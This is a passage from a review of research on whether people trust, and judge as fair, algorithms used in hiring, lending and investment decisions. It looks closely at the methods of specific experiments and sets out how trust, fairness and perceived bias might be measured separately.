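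Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021), in *Can Algorithms Legitimize Discrimination?*, found that people, including members of stigmatised groups, expect algorithms to treat everyone equally. This belief made them less willing to act against outcomes that might be discriminatory. It could explain why the system scored higher on integrity and why the mostly male lists lowered that score less, but not why people trusted the system less, because on its own the belief should increase trust.

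Another proposed reason is that discrimination by a machine makes people less angry. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, told participants about a technology company that hired almost no women because either a human resources specialist or an algorithm had given female applicants lower ratings. In an experiment with 770 people after exclusions, participants rated the algorithm's prejudice at 59 out of 100 and the specialist's at 75. Their outrage averaged 61 when the algorithm had screened the applications and 73 when the specialist had. Once the researchers accounted for perceived prejudice, there was no significant difference in outrage.

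These participants rated even the algorithm above the midpoint for prejudice, so they thought software could be prejudiced. The lower outrage also doesn't seem to come from ignorance about AI. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms, the gap in outrage was larger for people who said they knew more about AI.

Bigman and colleagues then tried to change how prejudiced the algorithm seemed. Outrage averaged 5.83 out of 7 when its programmers worked for a company with a reputation for sexism, about the same as for a human (5.85), and 4.96 when they worked for a company known for treating women well. But participants may just have been angrier at the sexist company. In another experiment, describing the algorithm as humanlike raised its perceived prejudice from 46 to 60 but left outrage at 52. Perceived prejudice probably affects outrage, but something else must have offset its effect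 in that experiment.

Most of these experiments don't explain why people trust a machine less to begin with, and outrage isn't the opposite of trust, but one experiment offers a clue. Before mentioning any discrimination, Bigman and colleagues told 458 participants whether an algorithm or a specialist screened the company's applications. Participants found screening by an algorithm less acceptable (57 out of 100) than screening by a specialist (73), and were more outraged at the company for using an algorithm (24 against 11). After learning about the discrimination, they still attributed less prejudice to the algorithm than to the specialist (62 against 69). Outrage at the company was by then similar in both groups.

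The shortlist experiment showed a similar pattern for acceptability rather than trust. People objected to the algorithm before it had done anything wrong, but later thought it less prejudiced than a human who had done the same thing. Such an objection might account for some of the 0.58-point gap in trust that ability and integrity leave unexplained.

Not everyone believes that machines are less prejudiced than humans. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, a conference poster by Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), reports four studies with 1,252 people, who thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who took the same action. One of the three researchers also led the outrage research, so a difference between rival laboratories is unlikely to explain the conflicting results. The wording of the stories may matter a great deal.

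The order of questions also affects how people rate AI. *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*, a University of Exeter announcement, describes a survey of 11,000 people in eight European countries about discrimination in public-sector hiring. Half rated the risk from AI first, and half rated the risk from human recruiters first. Those who rated human recruiters first saw AI more favourably. The announcement gives no effect sizes, but the result suggests that a high rating for impartiality can reflect a low opinion of people as much as confidence in a particular system.

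### Why an unbiased procedure can seem unfair

In *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) argue that software may remove human bias from personnel decisions and still seem unfair to employees, because it reduces them to numbers. They divide this "reductionism" into quantification, which is turning a person's qualities into numbers, and decontextualization, which is judging those numbers without the circumstances behind them. In their research, people considered decisions by algorithms less fair than identical decisions by humans, and perceived reductionism statistically explained at least part of the difference. Employees also felt less committed to an organisation that evaluated them by algorithm.

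Suppose the screening program counts how many years an applicant has held a job with "customer service" in the title. The 57-year-old applicant spent ten years handling complaints, but her title was "shop assistant", so the program gives her no points. It would also give no points to a 25-year-old man with the same history. She could agree that neither her age nor her sex affected her score and still call the procedure unfair, because it ignored the best evidence that she can do the job.

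Lack of bias is only one of the rules in Colquitt's account of procedural justice. An unbiased program can also follow the rule of consistency but break the rule of accuracy, and it may give the person it judges no chance to put her case or correct the mistake. She would appear satisfied if asked whether the program was biased, but not if asked whether it was fair.

Both answers stem from the program ignoring who she is. Personal dislike can't affect its decision, but neither can anything unusual about her. If an employer emphasises that the program applies the same criteria to everyone, applicants may think it less biased but also less able to judge them. None of these studies tested such a message.

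Reductionism explains low trust better than beliefs about prejudice do, because a program that misses important information will make bad choices. But it also predicts that people will rate software as less fair, and they don't always do so. In the experiment by Bigman and colleagues in which 458 people judged the company, participants rated the fairness of its hiring at an average of 18 out of 100 with the algorithm and 20 with the specialist. The difference was not significant. Bigman and colleagues point out that participants already knew about the discrimination, which may have outweighed any other objection.

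Kares and colleagues found no difference in fairness either, although half of their lists were balanced. But their participants were judging strangers, and people probably object more when a program reduces them to numbers than when it does so to someone else. The objection may therefore affect decision subjects more than professionals.

In some settings, using an algorithm makes a decision seem fairer. The University of Colorado's *Consumers are more tolerant when algorithms drive price discrimination* (2024) describes a study of an insurance company whose prices depended on customers' demographic group. People considered these prices fairer, and were more likely to buy, when they thought an algorithm had set them instead of a sales manager. Using an algorithm had no such benefit when prices varied with time and demand, or when disadvantaged customers got lower prices.

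Beliefs about prejudice could explain the difference. Customers may suspect that a manager who charges one group more dislikes that group, and replacing the manager with software removes that suspicion. There is no such suspicion to remove when a manager raises prices at busy times. People may also mind less when an insurer treats them as numbers than when an employer does.

### Identical loan assessments

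Mok and colleagues found no such advantage for algorithms. They showed 179 people in the US ten loan applicants, with an assessment of each labelled as coming from either a credit analyst or a statistical model. The assessments were the same under both labels. Participants guessed whether each assessment was right, learned whether the applicant had repaid, and rated the assessment.

Four of the ten predictions were wrong, each for an applicant who was predicted not to repay but later did. In the biased version all four applicants were women, and in the unbiased version two were women and two were men. At the end, participants rated the model's predictions as less fair than the analyst's (by 0.33 standard deviations) and were less keen for their own bank to use the model (by 0.53 standard deviations).

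Before the first mistake, people rated the model and the analyst about equally. After it, in the biased version, perceived fairness fell by 0.43 standard deviations more for the model than for the analyst, and willingness to trust the model with real loans fell by 0.46 more. Mok and colleagues conclude that people punish an algorithm more than a human for the same biased mistake, which contradicts the shortlist experiment.

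The evidence that bias in particular caused the model's larger drop in ratings is weak, and people may have rated it lower mainly because it was wrong. In the unbiased version, the model's ratings also fell further than the analyst's, by 0.11 to 0.35 standard deviations depending on the question. Those gaps weren't significant, but with about 45 people in each group, the gaps in the biased and unbiased versions would have to differ by nearly 0.6 standard deviations for the difference to be significant. For fairness and trust, they differed by at most about 0.35.

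The two experiments also gave people different information. Participants in the loan study saw that the rejected women had repaid, so every biased assessment was also a proven error. In the shortlist experiment, nobody learned how well the chosen men performed. Both results would make sense if people forgive a machine's apparent bias more easily than its mistakes. But the studies differed in many other ways, including the country, the task and the participants' role.

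Mok and colleagues also asked whether predictions were fair, not whether the source was biased. A participant could have thought the model was impartial but crude, and rated its predictions unfair for that reason. The written comments offer little support for this, because more people complained that the model was unfair to women (8 of 34 coded comments) than complained that the analyst was (4 of 44), though that difference could easily be due to chance.

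### People who distrust human decision-makers

In these comparisons, people's ratings of a machine depend partly on what they think of the human alternative. Writing about healthcare, Lee and Rich (2021) noted in *Who Is Included in Human Perceptions of AI?* that research finding less trust in algorithms may not apply to marginalised communities, whose members can have good reason to mistrust human decision-makers. They asked whether people with such mistrust would still find human decisions fairer and more trustworthy than decisions by AI. If a patient expects a doctor to dismiss her symptoms because of her race, a machine's supposed lack of prejudice could matter much more to her than to a patient who has always trusted doctors.

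Evidence from hiring and other evaluations supports the same conclusion. Jago and Laurin found that people were more interested in being evaluated by an algorithm when they expected discrimination. *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?* (Pethig and Kroenung, 2022) found that unemployed women chose an algorithm more often when the alternative evaluator was a man. That choice doesn't show that the women trusted the algorithm, because they may have distrusted the man more.

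Members of disadvantaged groups don't generally regard algorithms as fair. In a 2018 Pew survey of 4,594 US adults, 45% of black respondents and 25% of white respondents considered financial algorithms unfair. For algorithms in criminal justice, the figures were 61% and 49%.

Being discriminated against by an algorithm also seems to lower both trust and perceived fairness. In an experiment with 604 people, Poong Oh, a researcher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, found that people of colour rated an algorithm as less fair and trusted it less when it discriminated against them. This experiment gives stronger evidence than the earlier ones on bias that it matters whom the bias harms.

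People may also react differently depending on how an algorithm comes to discriminate. In *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026) used existing data and four experiments to test when racial minorities, women and older adults turn against a company whose algorithm disadvantages them. They didn't repeat the shortlist task, but they found that reactions were more negative when the algorithm seemed to sort people into social groups as a human would.

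Unrepresentative training data and proxies such as zip codes gave that impression, but rules based on factual statistics about a group did not. The distinction is slightly odd, because a statistical rule may judge people by their group even more openly than a proxy does. But it suggests that people can still see a system as impartial after a biased result if the cause looks mathematical. In the shortlist experiment, participants never learned why the system had picked mostly men, so they could assume an innocent technical cause. That may be one reason its integrity rating held up better than the colleague's.

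## Do people act on their trust or on their view of fairness?

People's behaviour towards automated systems doesn't clearly follow either judgement. In some experiments people reject a system after learning that it is biased, and in others they keep following it. Most real job applicants who could choose an AI interviewer did so, but perhaps because it was quicker. Researchers who observe behaviour rarely ask the same people about both trust and fairness, so they have to guess people's attitudes from their actions, even though different attitudes can lead to the same action.

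### Choosing between a fair model and a more profitable one

Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023), in *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, asked 1,326 people in the US to choose between two investment models in each of 48 rounds. Participants saw each model's past returns for men and women. The fair model had the same returns for both sexes, while the biased model had higher returns for one sex but also a higher average return. Some participants saw the returns as text and others as a bar chart. Some invested for themselves and others for a client whose sex they didn't know.

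In one round, the fair model returned 50% to everyone, while the biased model returned 40% to men and 80% to women, an average of 60%. A woman investing $10 for herself would get back $15 from the fair model and $18 from the biased one, so choosing the fair model would cost her $3. A man investing the same amount would get back $15 from the fair model and $14 from the biased one, so he would do better with the fair model whether or not he cared about fairness. For a client equally likely to be a man or a woman, the expected amount is $15 from the fair model and $16 from the biased one.

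The table shows how often participants chose the fair model.

| Who the participant invested for | Sex that the biased model favoured | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | Participant's own | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Themselves | The other | 49.6% | 68.5% |
| A client | Participant's own | 35.0% | 41.6% |
| A client | The other | 41.7% | 58.4% |

Women chose the fair model more often than men in every row (48.7% to 35.9% overall). Which sex the bias favoured mattered much more when people invested for themselves than when they invested for a client. It still mattered with a client, even though they had nothing to gain and didn't know the client's sex. Perhaps they pictured a client like themselves, or disliked seeing their own group treated worse.

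People were less selfish when deciding for a client, but they chose the fair model only slightly more often. Among men, 33.4% chose it for themselves and 38.4% for a client; among women, the shares were 47.3% and 50.0%. Gaba and colleagues also say people were 3.25 times more likely to choose the fair model for a client. That figure can't refer to these percentages, but it may be an odds ratio for one combination of conditions. In a later experiment, 39.4% chose the fair model for a client and 39.1% for themselves.

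The most informative rounds are those in which the biased model paid the participant's own sex the same as the fair one and paid the other sex more. For example, a woman might see one model that paid everyone 50% and another that paid women 50% and men 70%. In these rounds, 41.4% of women chose the biased model, so most turned it down even though choosing it would not have lowered their own pay. Among men, 69.3% chose it, even though it paid women more.

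### Text, bar charts and a warning label

Participants chose the fair model in 49.8% of rounds when they read the returns as text and in 34.8% when they saw bar charts. Gaba and colleagues suggest that numbers make it easy to calculate the gap between men and women, while a chart draws attention to the tallest bar. With over 1,200 men and women in this comparison, a difference of 15 percentage points is very unlikely to be chance.

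It may not hold for every set of returns, though. In a second experiment, 410 people saw one of eight wordings or one of four chart styles, and the difference slightly reversed, with 42.7% choosing the fair model from charts and 41.0% from text. Gaba and colleagues argue that the two experiments aren't comparable, because the second used only two sizes of bias. They report the reversal as highly significant (*p* < .001), but they got this result by treating 100 random redraws of the same participants' answers as new data. With enough redraws, that method makes any difference significant. With about 205 people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap this small.

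A warning label had a much larger effect. In a third experiment, 209 people saw bar charts, some of which carried the warning "This robot is unfair to a specific gender". Without a warning, participants chose the fair model 38.0% of the time. This figure rose to 54.2% when the warning was on the biased model and fell to 25.4% when it was on the fair model, although the chart showed equal pay for men and women under that model.

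A false label of bias therefore made people avoid the fairer model. They may have believed the label over the chart, or assumed it referred to something the chart didn't show. Some may have taken it as a hint about which answer the researchers wanted. An employer or regulator who labels a system as biased should be sure the label is correct.

### What the choice measures

Gaba and colleagues treat the choice as a measure of trust, modelled on economists' trust games. They preferred it to a questionnaire because self-reports can be inaccurate and often correlate only weakly with behaviour. Those weaknesses are a good reason to collect both measures, but they don't make the choice a measure of trust alone.

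Let *g* be the gap between the biased model's returns to men and women, and *d* the extra return that the participant would get from the biased model. Let *f* and *m* be the weights that the participant gives to fairness and money, and *t* how much more they trust the fair model to perform as its record suggests. They choose the fair model when

$$f g + t > m d$$

In the example above, *g* is 40 percentage points, while *d* is 30 for a woman and −10 for a man. The man chooses the fair model even if *f* and *t* are both zero. The woman chooses it only if fairness and trust together outweigh 30 points of return, and her choice doesn't show whether fairness or trust was the reason. Changing the returns from round to round helps separate fairness from money but not from trust, because a bigger gap between the sexes may also make a model look less reliable.

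Some participants said they had picked the model that treated men and women more equally, which suggests that they acted on their view of fairness. Others said they had picked the one that was "safe" or "reliable", which is closer to trust. Participants had to invest with one of the two models and received the same pay whatever they did, so anyone who trusted neither model could not show it by their choice, and nobody lost money by trusting the wrong one.

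### Choosing the decision-maker before seeing the decision

In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) let people choose whether a human or an algorithm would make a decision about them. The participants, almost all students, earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and a puzzle. The researchers then paired them, and the decision-maker could redistribute each pair's tokens. The human was an uninvolved person instructed to decide fairly, and the algorithm was based on a survey of 506 people. If 76% of them would have left a certain kind of earnings unchanged, the algorithm left those earnings unchanged with a probability of 76%.

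Participants chose the algorithm over the human 63.25% of the time. Chugunova and Luhan had expected this preference to depend on the risk of human bias, so in another version the human could see which of two paintings each participant liked. Earlier research had shown that even such a trivial preference can lead people to favour their own group. The share choosing the algorithm was almost the same in this version, at 63.89%, but participants rated the decisions about a third of a point less fair on a 7-point scale. The possibility of bias seems to have affected their fairness ratings but not their choice between the human and the algorithm.

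Participants also rated human decisions as slightly fairer than the algorithm's, by 0.24 points, and were more satisfied with them, by 0.25 points, after adjustment for what each decision had given them. The fairness difference shrank to 0.12 points and was no longer significant when Chugunova and Luhan added participants who had been given no choice of decision-maker. Fairness ratings depended more on whether a decision followed a recognisable principle of fairness. Decisions that did not were rated 1.38 points less fair, and they made up 13% of the algorithm's decisions but only 3% of the humans'.

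Participants could choose an algorithm and later prefer a human's decisions without contradicting themselves, because they made all six choices before they saw any decision. Their choices reflected what they expected, and they rated the decisions only after seeing them. They had no further choices after that, so the experiment can't show whether people who found the algorithm unfair would have switched to a human.

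In Chugunova and Luhan's study, people who thought humans were better at making fair decisions were somewhat more likely to choose the human, as were those who thought it easy for humans to be unbiased, but neither link was significant at the usual 5% level. A score for how trusting people were in general had no detectable link with their choice. The study didn't ask about trust in this particular algorithm, which might have predicted the choice better. The algorithm also reflected the views of several hundred people, so those who chose it may have done so partly because they preferred many people's judgement to one stranger's.

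### Following advice case by case

Many professionals don't choose between systems. They have one system and decide in each case how far to follow it. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in Fair Algorithms*, studied this in a pilot experiment with 103 people, who estimated how likely it was that someone in the US census had a job. They made an estimate, saw a model's prediction and revised their estimate. They then learned the person's gender and could revise it again. The measure of reliance was the weight of advice:

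$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{revised estimate} - \text{earlier estimate}|}{|\text{model's prediction} - \text{earlier estimate}|}$$

The researchers capped the weight at 1. If someone first says 40%, sees a prediction of 80% and moves to 60%, the weight is 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5.

The fair model was right about 79.4% of men and 79.2% of women, and the unfair model about 82.0% of men and 79.2% of women. The unfair model was therefore more accurate for men and equally accurate for women. Participants saw these figures as they worked, so anyone who cared only about accuracy had a reason to follow the unfair model more.

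Participants gave the fair model slightly more weight before they knew the person's gender (0.52 against 0.48, *p* = .061) and slightly less once they knew it (0.41 against 0.45, *p* = .052). This reversal may well be noise, because neither difference is significant at the 5% level, and regressions that took account of each person's repeated answers found no detectable effect. Cerrato and colleagues plan a larger experiment.

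In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested whether a warning about ethnic bias changes parole decisions. Forty-eight people in the US decided fictional parole cases without help, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed bias. Everyone did all three, in varying order.

People agreed with the AI about as often with the chart (56.6%) as without it (58.9%; *p* = .305). But the researchers had simulated the recommendations to be right only half the time, and a participant who ignored them would still have agreed with about half, so people relied on the AI little even without the chart. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 6.6 points to a rise of 2.1, so the chart could have removed most of that reliance or none of it. The comparison also combines charts that showed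 high bias with an equal number that showed low bias.

Daish and colleagues conclude that the chart made decisions fairer, because the gaps in accuracy between groups of parole candidates were smaller with it. But they measured the size of each gap regardless of direction, and participants made 8 decisions without help, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart. Gaps measured this way shrink as people make more decisions, even if nobody is biased. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of the average gap for an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time, about as often as participants were.

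| Condition | Decisions | Gap by race | Gap by sex | Gap from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 26.6 points | 24.5 points | 27 points |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 16.7 points | 17.2 points | 19 points |
| Recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 points | 11.0 points | 14 points |

Chance alone would produce almost the same pattern. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the number of decisions wouldn't distort the results, but these figures suggest it did. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think the chart made anyone fairer. It also included no ratings of trust or perceived fairness.

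*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024) links behaviour to fairness ratings more directly. Participants predicted people's occupations from short biographies with help from an AI, and some saw which words had influenced its recommendation. They tended to override recommendations that matched gender stereotypes when the highlighted words were about gender rather than the job, and to leave stereotyped mistakes in place when the words seemed relevant to the job. Participants' fairness ratings were related to how closely they followed the AI, but the explanations didn't help them tell its correct recommendations from its mistakes.

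So perceived fairness can be related to people's use of a system, which might be expected to depend on trust. The evidence from other experiments is mixed. In the loan study by Goyal and colleagues, explanations made people rate a model as less fair, but also made them turn down more women, as the model did. In the shortlist experiment by Langer and colleagues, people trusted the system less than the colleague but accepted its lists about as often. They rejected most of the lists that were mainly male, whether the system or the colleague had made them.

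The difference may arise because a mostly male list shows the bias all at once, and the participant has to approve or reject the list as a whole. A loan officer sees one applicant at a time, and each rejection can look reasonable. The warning labels in the investment experiment also applied to a whole model. But Schoeffer and colleagues found overrides in individual cases, so this can't be the full explanation.

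### Job applicants with a real job to win

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a field experiment with about 70,000 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. A recruitment firm randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The experiment studied automated interviews rather than automated decisions, because human recruiters made every hiring decision, as the AI told applicants.

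Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% chose the AI. Some may have done so for convenience rather than out of trust, because the AI could interview them at any time, including straight after the invitation, while a recruiter had to find a time. The way the firm offered the choice may also have mattered. If remote applicants didn't answer the invitation in time, the AI phoned them, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted. Among remote applicants, 82% chose the AI, compared with 69% of those who came to a recruitment centre, where a recruiter asked them.

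Attitudes to AI were somewhat related to the choice. Of the survey respondents who expected AI to affect them positively at work, 77% chose the AI interviewer, but so did 65% of those who expected a negative effect. Many people evidently used a technology they thought would harm them. Applicants who chose the AI also had slightly lower test scores, so some may have hoped it would rate them more leniently.

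Applicants were about as likely to accept a job offer after an AI interview (92.1%) as after a human one (93.6%, *p* = .086). High acceptance is weak evidence of trust, though, because only about 9% of applicants received an offer, and they had got the result they wanted. Someone who needs the work may also accept an offer after an interview they thought was unfair.

In a survey, applicants rated AI and human interviews about equally fair (*p* = .68), but fewer reported gender discrimination by the AI (3.3%) than by a human recruiter (6.0%, *p* = .020). The totals printed in the paper don't match these percentages, apparently because the totals leave out the people who answered yes. Only 14% of the applicants the firm invited completed the survey, and the human figure is based on 22 people.

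A difference of 2.7 percentage points in reported discrimination could hardly change the average fairness rating. Even if everyone who felt discriminated against rated fairness three points lower, the average would change by only about 0.08 points. The survey results are therefore compatible with a close link between perceived bias and perceived fairness, even though it might seem that only perceived bias changed.

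The recruiters used the AI's interviews to decide whom to hire. They scored these interviews slightly higher than their own, but the scores had less influence on their decisions. An interview score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by 9.1 percentage points when the recruiter had done the interview, and by about 4.4 points when the AI had. Adjusted for applicants' backgrounds and other factors, the figures were 10.0 and 7.1 points. The recruiters may have distrusted the AI, and 61% of those surveyed expected its interviews to be worse. They may also have relied more on conversations they had taken part in.

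As *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* points out, the experiment covers one company, one labour market and one type of job. Applicants for jobs that are easier to find elsewhere might withdraw more readily.

### Applicants who walk away

In the Philippines, applicants said they were unwilling to go on talking to an AI in about 5% of the AI interviews with transcripts. Refusing is a clearer sign of an objection than a choice between interviewers, because it could lose them the job. But it doesn't show whether they thought the AI was unfair, doubted its competence or simply disliked talking to it.

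Dropout was much higher in a US field experiment with over 3,000 applicants for technology jobs. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, compared recorded interviews, in which applicants answer questions online with no interviewer present, with live online interviews and with no interview. Relative to no interview, recorded interviews reduced the share of applicants who continued by 45 percentage points, and live interviews reduced it by 17 points. Women were about 5 points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview.

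To find out why, Avery and colleagues described the hiring process to over 600 other people interested in such jobs. These people considered recorded interviews less fair than live ones. They also expected more competition, because an employer can invite more applicants to record answers. This is the best evidence here that perceived unfairness makes people withdraw. But the people surveyed weren't the applicants who dropped out, and someone who expects hundreds of competitors has good reason to give up even if the process is fair.

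Effort also affects whether applicants stay. In *Better Together* (2025), another study of real vacancies, only 1,108 of the 4,323 applicants invited to an AI interview completed it. The paper attributes the low figure to the interview's length of 30 to 40 minutes. Counting dropouts is therefore an unreliable way to measure how many people object to AI, because some applicants leave for other reasons and some who object stay.

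Complaints and appeals are even harder to interpret. Suppose the 57-year-old applicant suspects that the screening program marked her down for her age. To complain, she needs to know that a program was involved, find someone to complain to, and think that complaining might help. She is also much less likely to complain if she got the job. A system with few complaints could be fair, or it could be so opaque that nobody knows what to complain about. Bonezzi and Ostinelli found that people who expected algorithms to treat everyone equally were less willing to act against possibly discriminatory outcomes. This suggests that perceived bias affects complaints, although people who are willing to act in an experiment may not file a real appeal.

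### Does trust predict use, and fairness predict complaint?

A simple possibility is that people use systems they trust and complain about systems they find unfair. This is plausible because someone deciding whether to use a system wants to know how well it will work, while someone deciding whether to complain is thinking about how it has already treated them. The rejected applicant might file a complaint about the screening program and still recommend it to a friend who runs a business.

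This division is still a conjecture. The withdrawal results from Avery and colleagues and the findings on willingness to act against discrimination fit it, but neither shows that fairness predicts these reactions better than trust does. The evidence on use fits it less well. Schoeffer and colleagues found that fairness ratings were related to how closely people followed an AI, and in the shortlist experiment, lower trust in the system didn't noticeably reduce acceptance. The warning label strongly affected which investment model people chose, but this could have been through trust, fairness or both.

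Testing the idea would require ratings of both trust and fairness from people who could later use the system, withdraw or complain. The recruitment firm in the Philippines came close, since it asked applicants about fairness and knew who took the job. But Jabarian and Henkel report no trust ratings or complaint data, and most of the applicants who might have had reason to complain never received an offer to accept or refuse.

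## How should trust, fairness and bias be measured so that a gap between them can be seen?

Researchers should use separate questions to measure trust, fairness and bias, ask them about the same decision at the same time, and then test directly whether a cue changed one answer more than another. Few studies do all of this. Many questionnaires mix the judgements, which can hide a gap. Differences in timing, or in how well each question measures its judgement, can create a gap that isn't there.

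### Survey questions that combine two judgements

The research firm Gartner (2025) reported that only 26% of job candidates trust AI to evaluate them fairly. This is really two questions in one. Suppose an employer asks 100 applicants about its screening program in two separate questions and gets these answers:

| | Would let the program decide | Would not |
|---|---|---|
| Expects a fair evaluation | 20 | 25 |
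| Expects an unfair evaluation | 10 | 45 |

Here 45 applicants expect fairness and 30 are willing to rely on the program. If the employer had asked only whether they trusted the program to evaluate them fairly, the 20 in the top left would have said yes. The 25 next to them could have answered either way, depending on whether they took "trust" to mean "expect" or "be willing to rely on", so the share answering yes could be anything from 20% to 45%.

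YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adults how much they trusted AI to do various things. About 32% trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to make unbiased decisions, and 23% to make ethical ones. So some people seem to think AI can be unbiased without being ethical, which fits the finding that people can see a system as impartial and still distrust it. But someone who answered "not at all" to the question about unbiased decisions may think AI is biased, or may just not want it making decisions.

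Surveys also differ in what they ask people to trust. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. People could lose trust in businesses without changing their minds about AI. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked how much of the time people can trust information generated by AI, which is mostly a question about accuracy. Comparing the two surveys' percentages as measures of "trust in AI" would be a mistake.

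### Overlapping questions and combined scores

Academic questionnaires have a less obvious version of the same problem. For example, Langer and colleagues used integrity questions about unbiased decisions. Suppose people learn that a system is biased and rate its integrity 0.9 points lower, while their ratings of its ability and benevolence stay the same. A trustworthiness score that averages the three falls by 0.3 points. Researchers could then report that bias reduces trustworthiness, when participants had only agreed that the system was biased.

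How much a fairness question affects a trust score depends on the length of the scale. In the mock interviews by Lau and colleagues, only one of the 27 pairs of words on the trust scale was about fairness. If everyone's answer to that pair fell by a full point, the average score would fall by less than 0.04 points. That pair could hardly have produced a false drop in trust, but the average would also have hidden a real change in perceived fairness.

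A single "trustworthy AI" score hides even more. Suppose a company asks one question about each of the seven requirements in the European guidelines, on 5-point scales, and averages the answers. One group of 100 people learns that the company's hiring program marks down older applicants, and another 100 people do not know this. If the first group rates fairness 0.8 points lower than the second and everything else the same, its average is lower by 0.8 ÷ 7, or about 0.11 points.

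If the standard deviation of the fairness answers is 1, fairness has fallen by 0.8 standard deviations, and the study is almost certain to detect it. If the standard deviation of the average is 0.6, the average has fallen by only 0.19 standard deviations, and the study has about a 27% chance of detecting that. If the same people also learned that the program was very accurate, and rated its accuracy 0.8 points higher, the average wouldn't change. Similarly, in the shortlist experiment, the system's lower ability rating and higher integrity rating cancelled out.

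### How researchers define and measure trust

Trust has no standard questionnaire. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) reviewed 83 papers that reported experiments on people's trust in AI. Only 22 defined trust, and those 22 used 11 different definitions.

Vereschak and colleagues identify three elements of trust: people are vulnerable, meaning they have something to lose; they expect things to go well; and trust is an attitude, not an act. Only three of the 11 definitions mentioned vulnerability. The review suggests calling the attitude "confidence" when people have nothing to lose. By that standard, many of the ratings in mock interviews and imaginary hiring tasks measure confidence rather than trust.

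Among the 32 papers that used questionnaires with several questions, Vereschak and colleagues found 21 different questionnaires. In 19 of these papers, the researchers had altered an existing questionnaire, for example by changing words or dropping questions. In eight of the 19, they didn't report what they had changed, and none of the researchers checked that the altered version still worked. Another 24 papers relied on a single question.

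Nearly half of the questions in the most popular questionnaire, which 11 papers used, are about distrust. Researchers reverse those answers and average them with the rest. That makes sense if distrust is just low trust, but many researchers now think people can feel trust and distrust at once. Someone could rely on a screening program for routine checks and still be suspicious of its purpose, and the average would make her look indifferent.

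About 94% of the experiments in the review studied the trust of people who used the system directly. Hardly any asked the people affected by its decisions. The review covers papers up to the start of 2021, so it leaves out most of the research on hiring and lending described earlier.

Vereschak and colleagues recommend choosing a trust questionnaire by starting from a definition of trust and using an established set of questions that covers both vulnerability and positive expectations, such as Mayer's. This is good advice, but a questionnaire can match the definition and still contain a question about fairness. Anyone looking for a gap between trust and perceived fairness has to read the questions one by one and move any that mention bias or fairness to a separate scale.

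### The parts of fairness respond to different cues

A single fairness score can hide differences too. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people to judge how a bank had handled a loan application from a fictional customer called Kim. Kim was always rejected. The descriptions varied in four ways:

- The bank either explained how each piece of information had affected the decision and what would have changed it, or gave no explanation.
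- The system was fully automated, or a bank employee checked the decisions about which it had low confidence.
- Kim couldn't appeal, could object and send more information, or could ask for a new decision by a different person.
- The loan was for a house or a holiday.

Explanations greatly increased informational fairness (η²ₚ = .22, or roughly one standard deviation). The chance to appeal increased procedural fairness (η²ₚ = .14), and the two kinds of appeal increased it by about the same amount. Human oversight had no detectable effect on procedural fairness, and the purpose of the loan didn't change any of these results.

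A study that asked only whether the process was fair overall would have missed much of this. In Yurrita and colleagues' study, overall fairness ratings were 0.87 points higher for each extra point of procedural fairness, but only 0.27 points higher for each extra point of informational fairness. An employer who started explaining its rejections and measured only overall fairness might therefore conclude that the explanations had achieved little.

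Even the procedural fairness score was too broad, because averaging its seven questions makes the improvement from appeals look more general than it was. The largest improvement was on the question about whether the decision could be corrected (η²ₚ = .46), which nearly repeats what participants had just read. On a scale from −3 to 3, ratings of whether Kim had a voice in the process rose from −1.84 without an appeal to −0.81 or −0.65 with one, so most people still thought that Kim had little say.

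The result for human oversight is compatible with the later study of illegal holiday rentals, in which adding a civil servant made the process seem much fairer, because the human's role differed. The civil servant made the final decision, while Kim's bank used an employee only to check uncertain cases. "Human involvement" is too vague to describe a cue because it covers both roles, and "fairness" is similarly too vague to describe a rating.

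### Timing, question order and background information

The simplest way to avoid the timing problem in the mock interviews is to ask about both trust and fairness after the decision. Researchers who want to know how the decision changed people's views also need ratings from before it. But people may remember their first answers and try to be consistent, so only a random half should give early ratings. If the later ratings of the two halves match, the early questions did not affect them.

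Question order is harder to deal with. In the University of Exeter's preregistered survey experiment with over 11,000 people in eight European countries, people worried less about discrimination by AI if they had rated human recruiters first. The university's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* adds that people who had rated AI first were more worried about human recruiters.

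Researchers usually deal with order effects by randomising the order and averaging the results. That wouldn't work here. Suppose that worry, on a 5-point scale, averages as follows:

| | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination by AI | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Discrimination by human recruiters | 3.2 | 3.4 |

In an invented example, people who rate AI first give it an average of 3.0 and then give human recruiters 3.4. People who rate human recruiters first give them 3.2 and then give AI 2.8. The gap is 0.4 in both orders, so averaging the orders also gives 0.4. But the first ratings, made before people compared the two, differ by only 0.2 (3.0 for AI and 3.2 for human recruiters). Both orders exaggerate the gap in the same direction, and only a comparison of the first ratings shows this.

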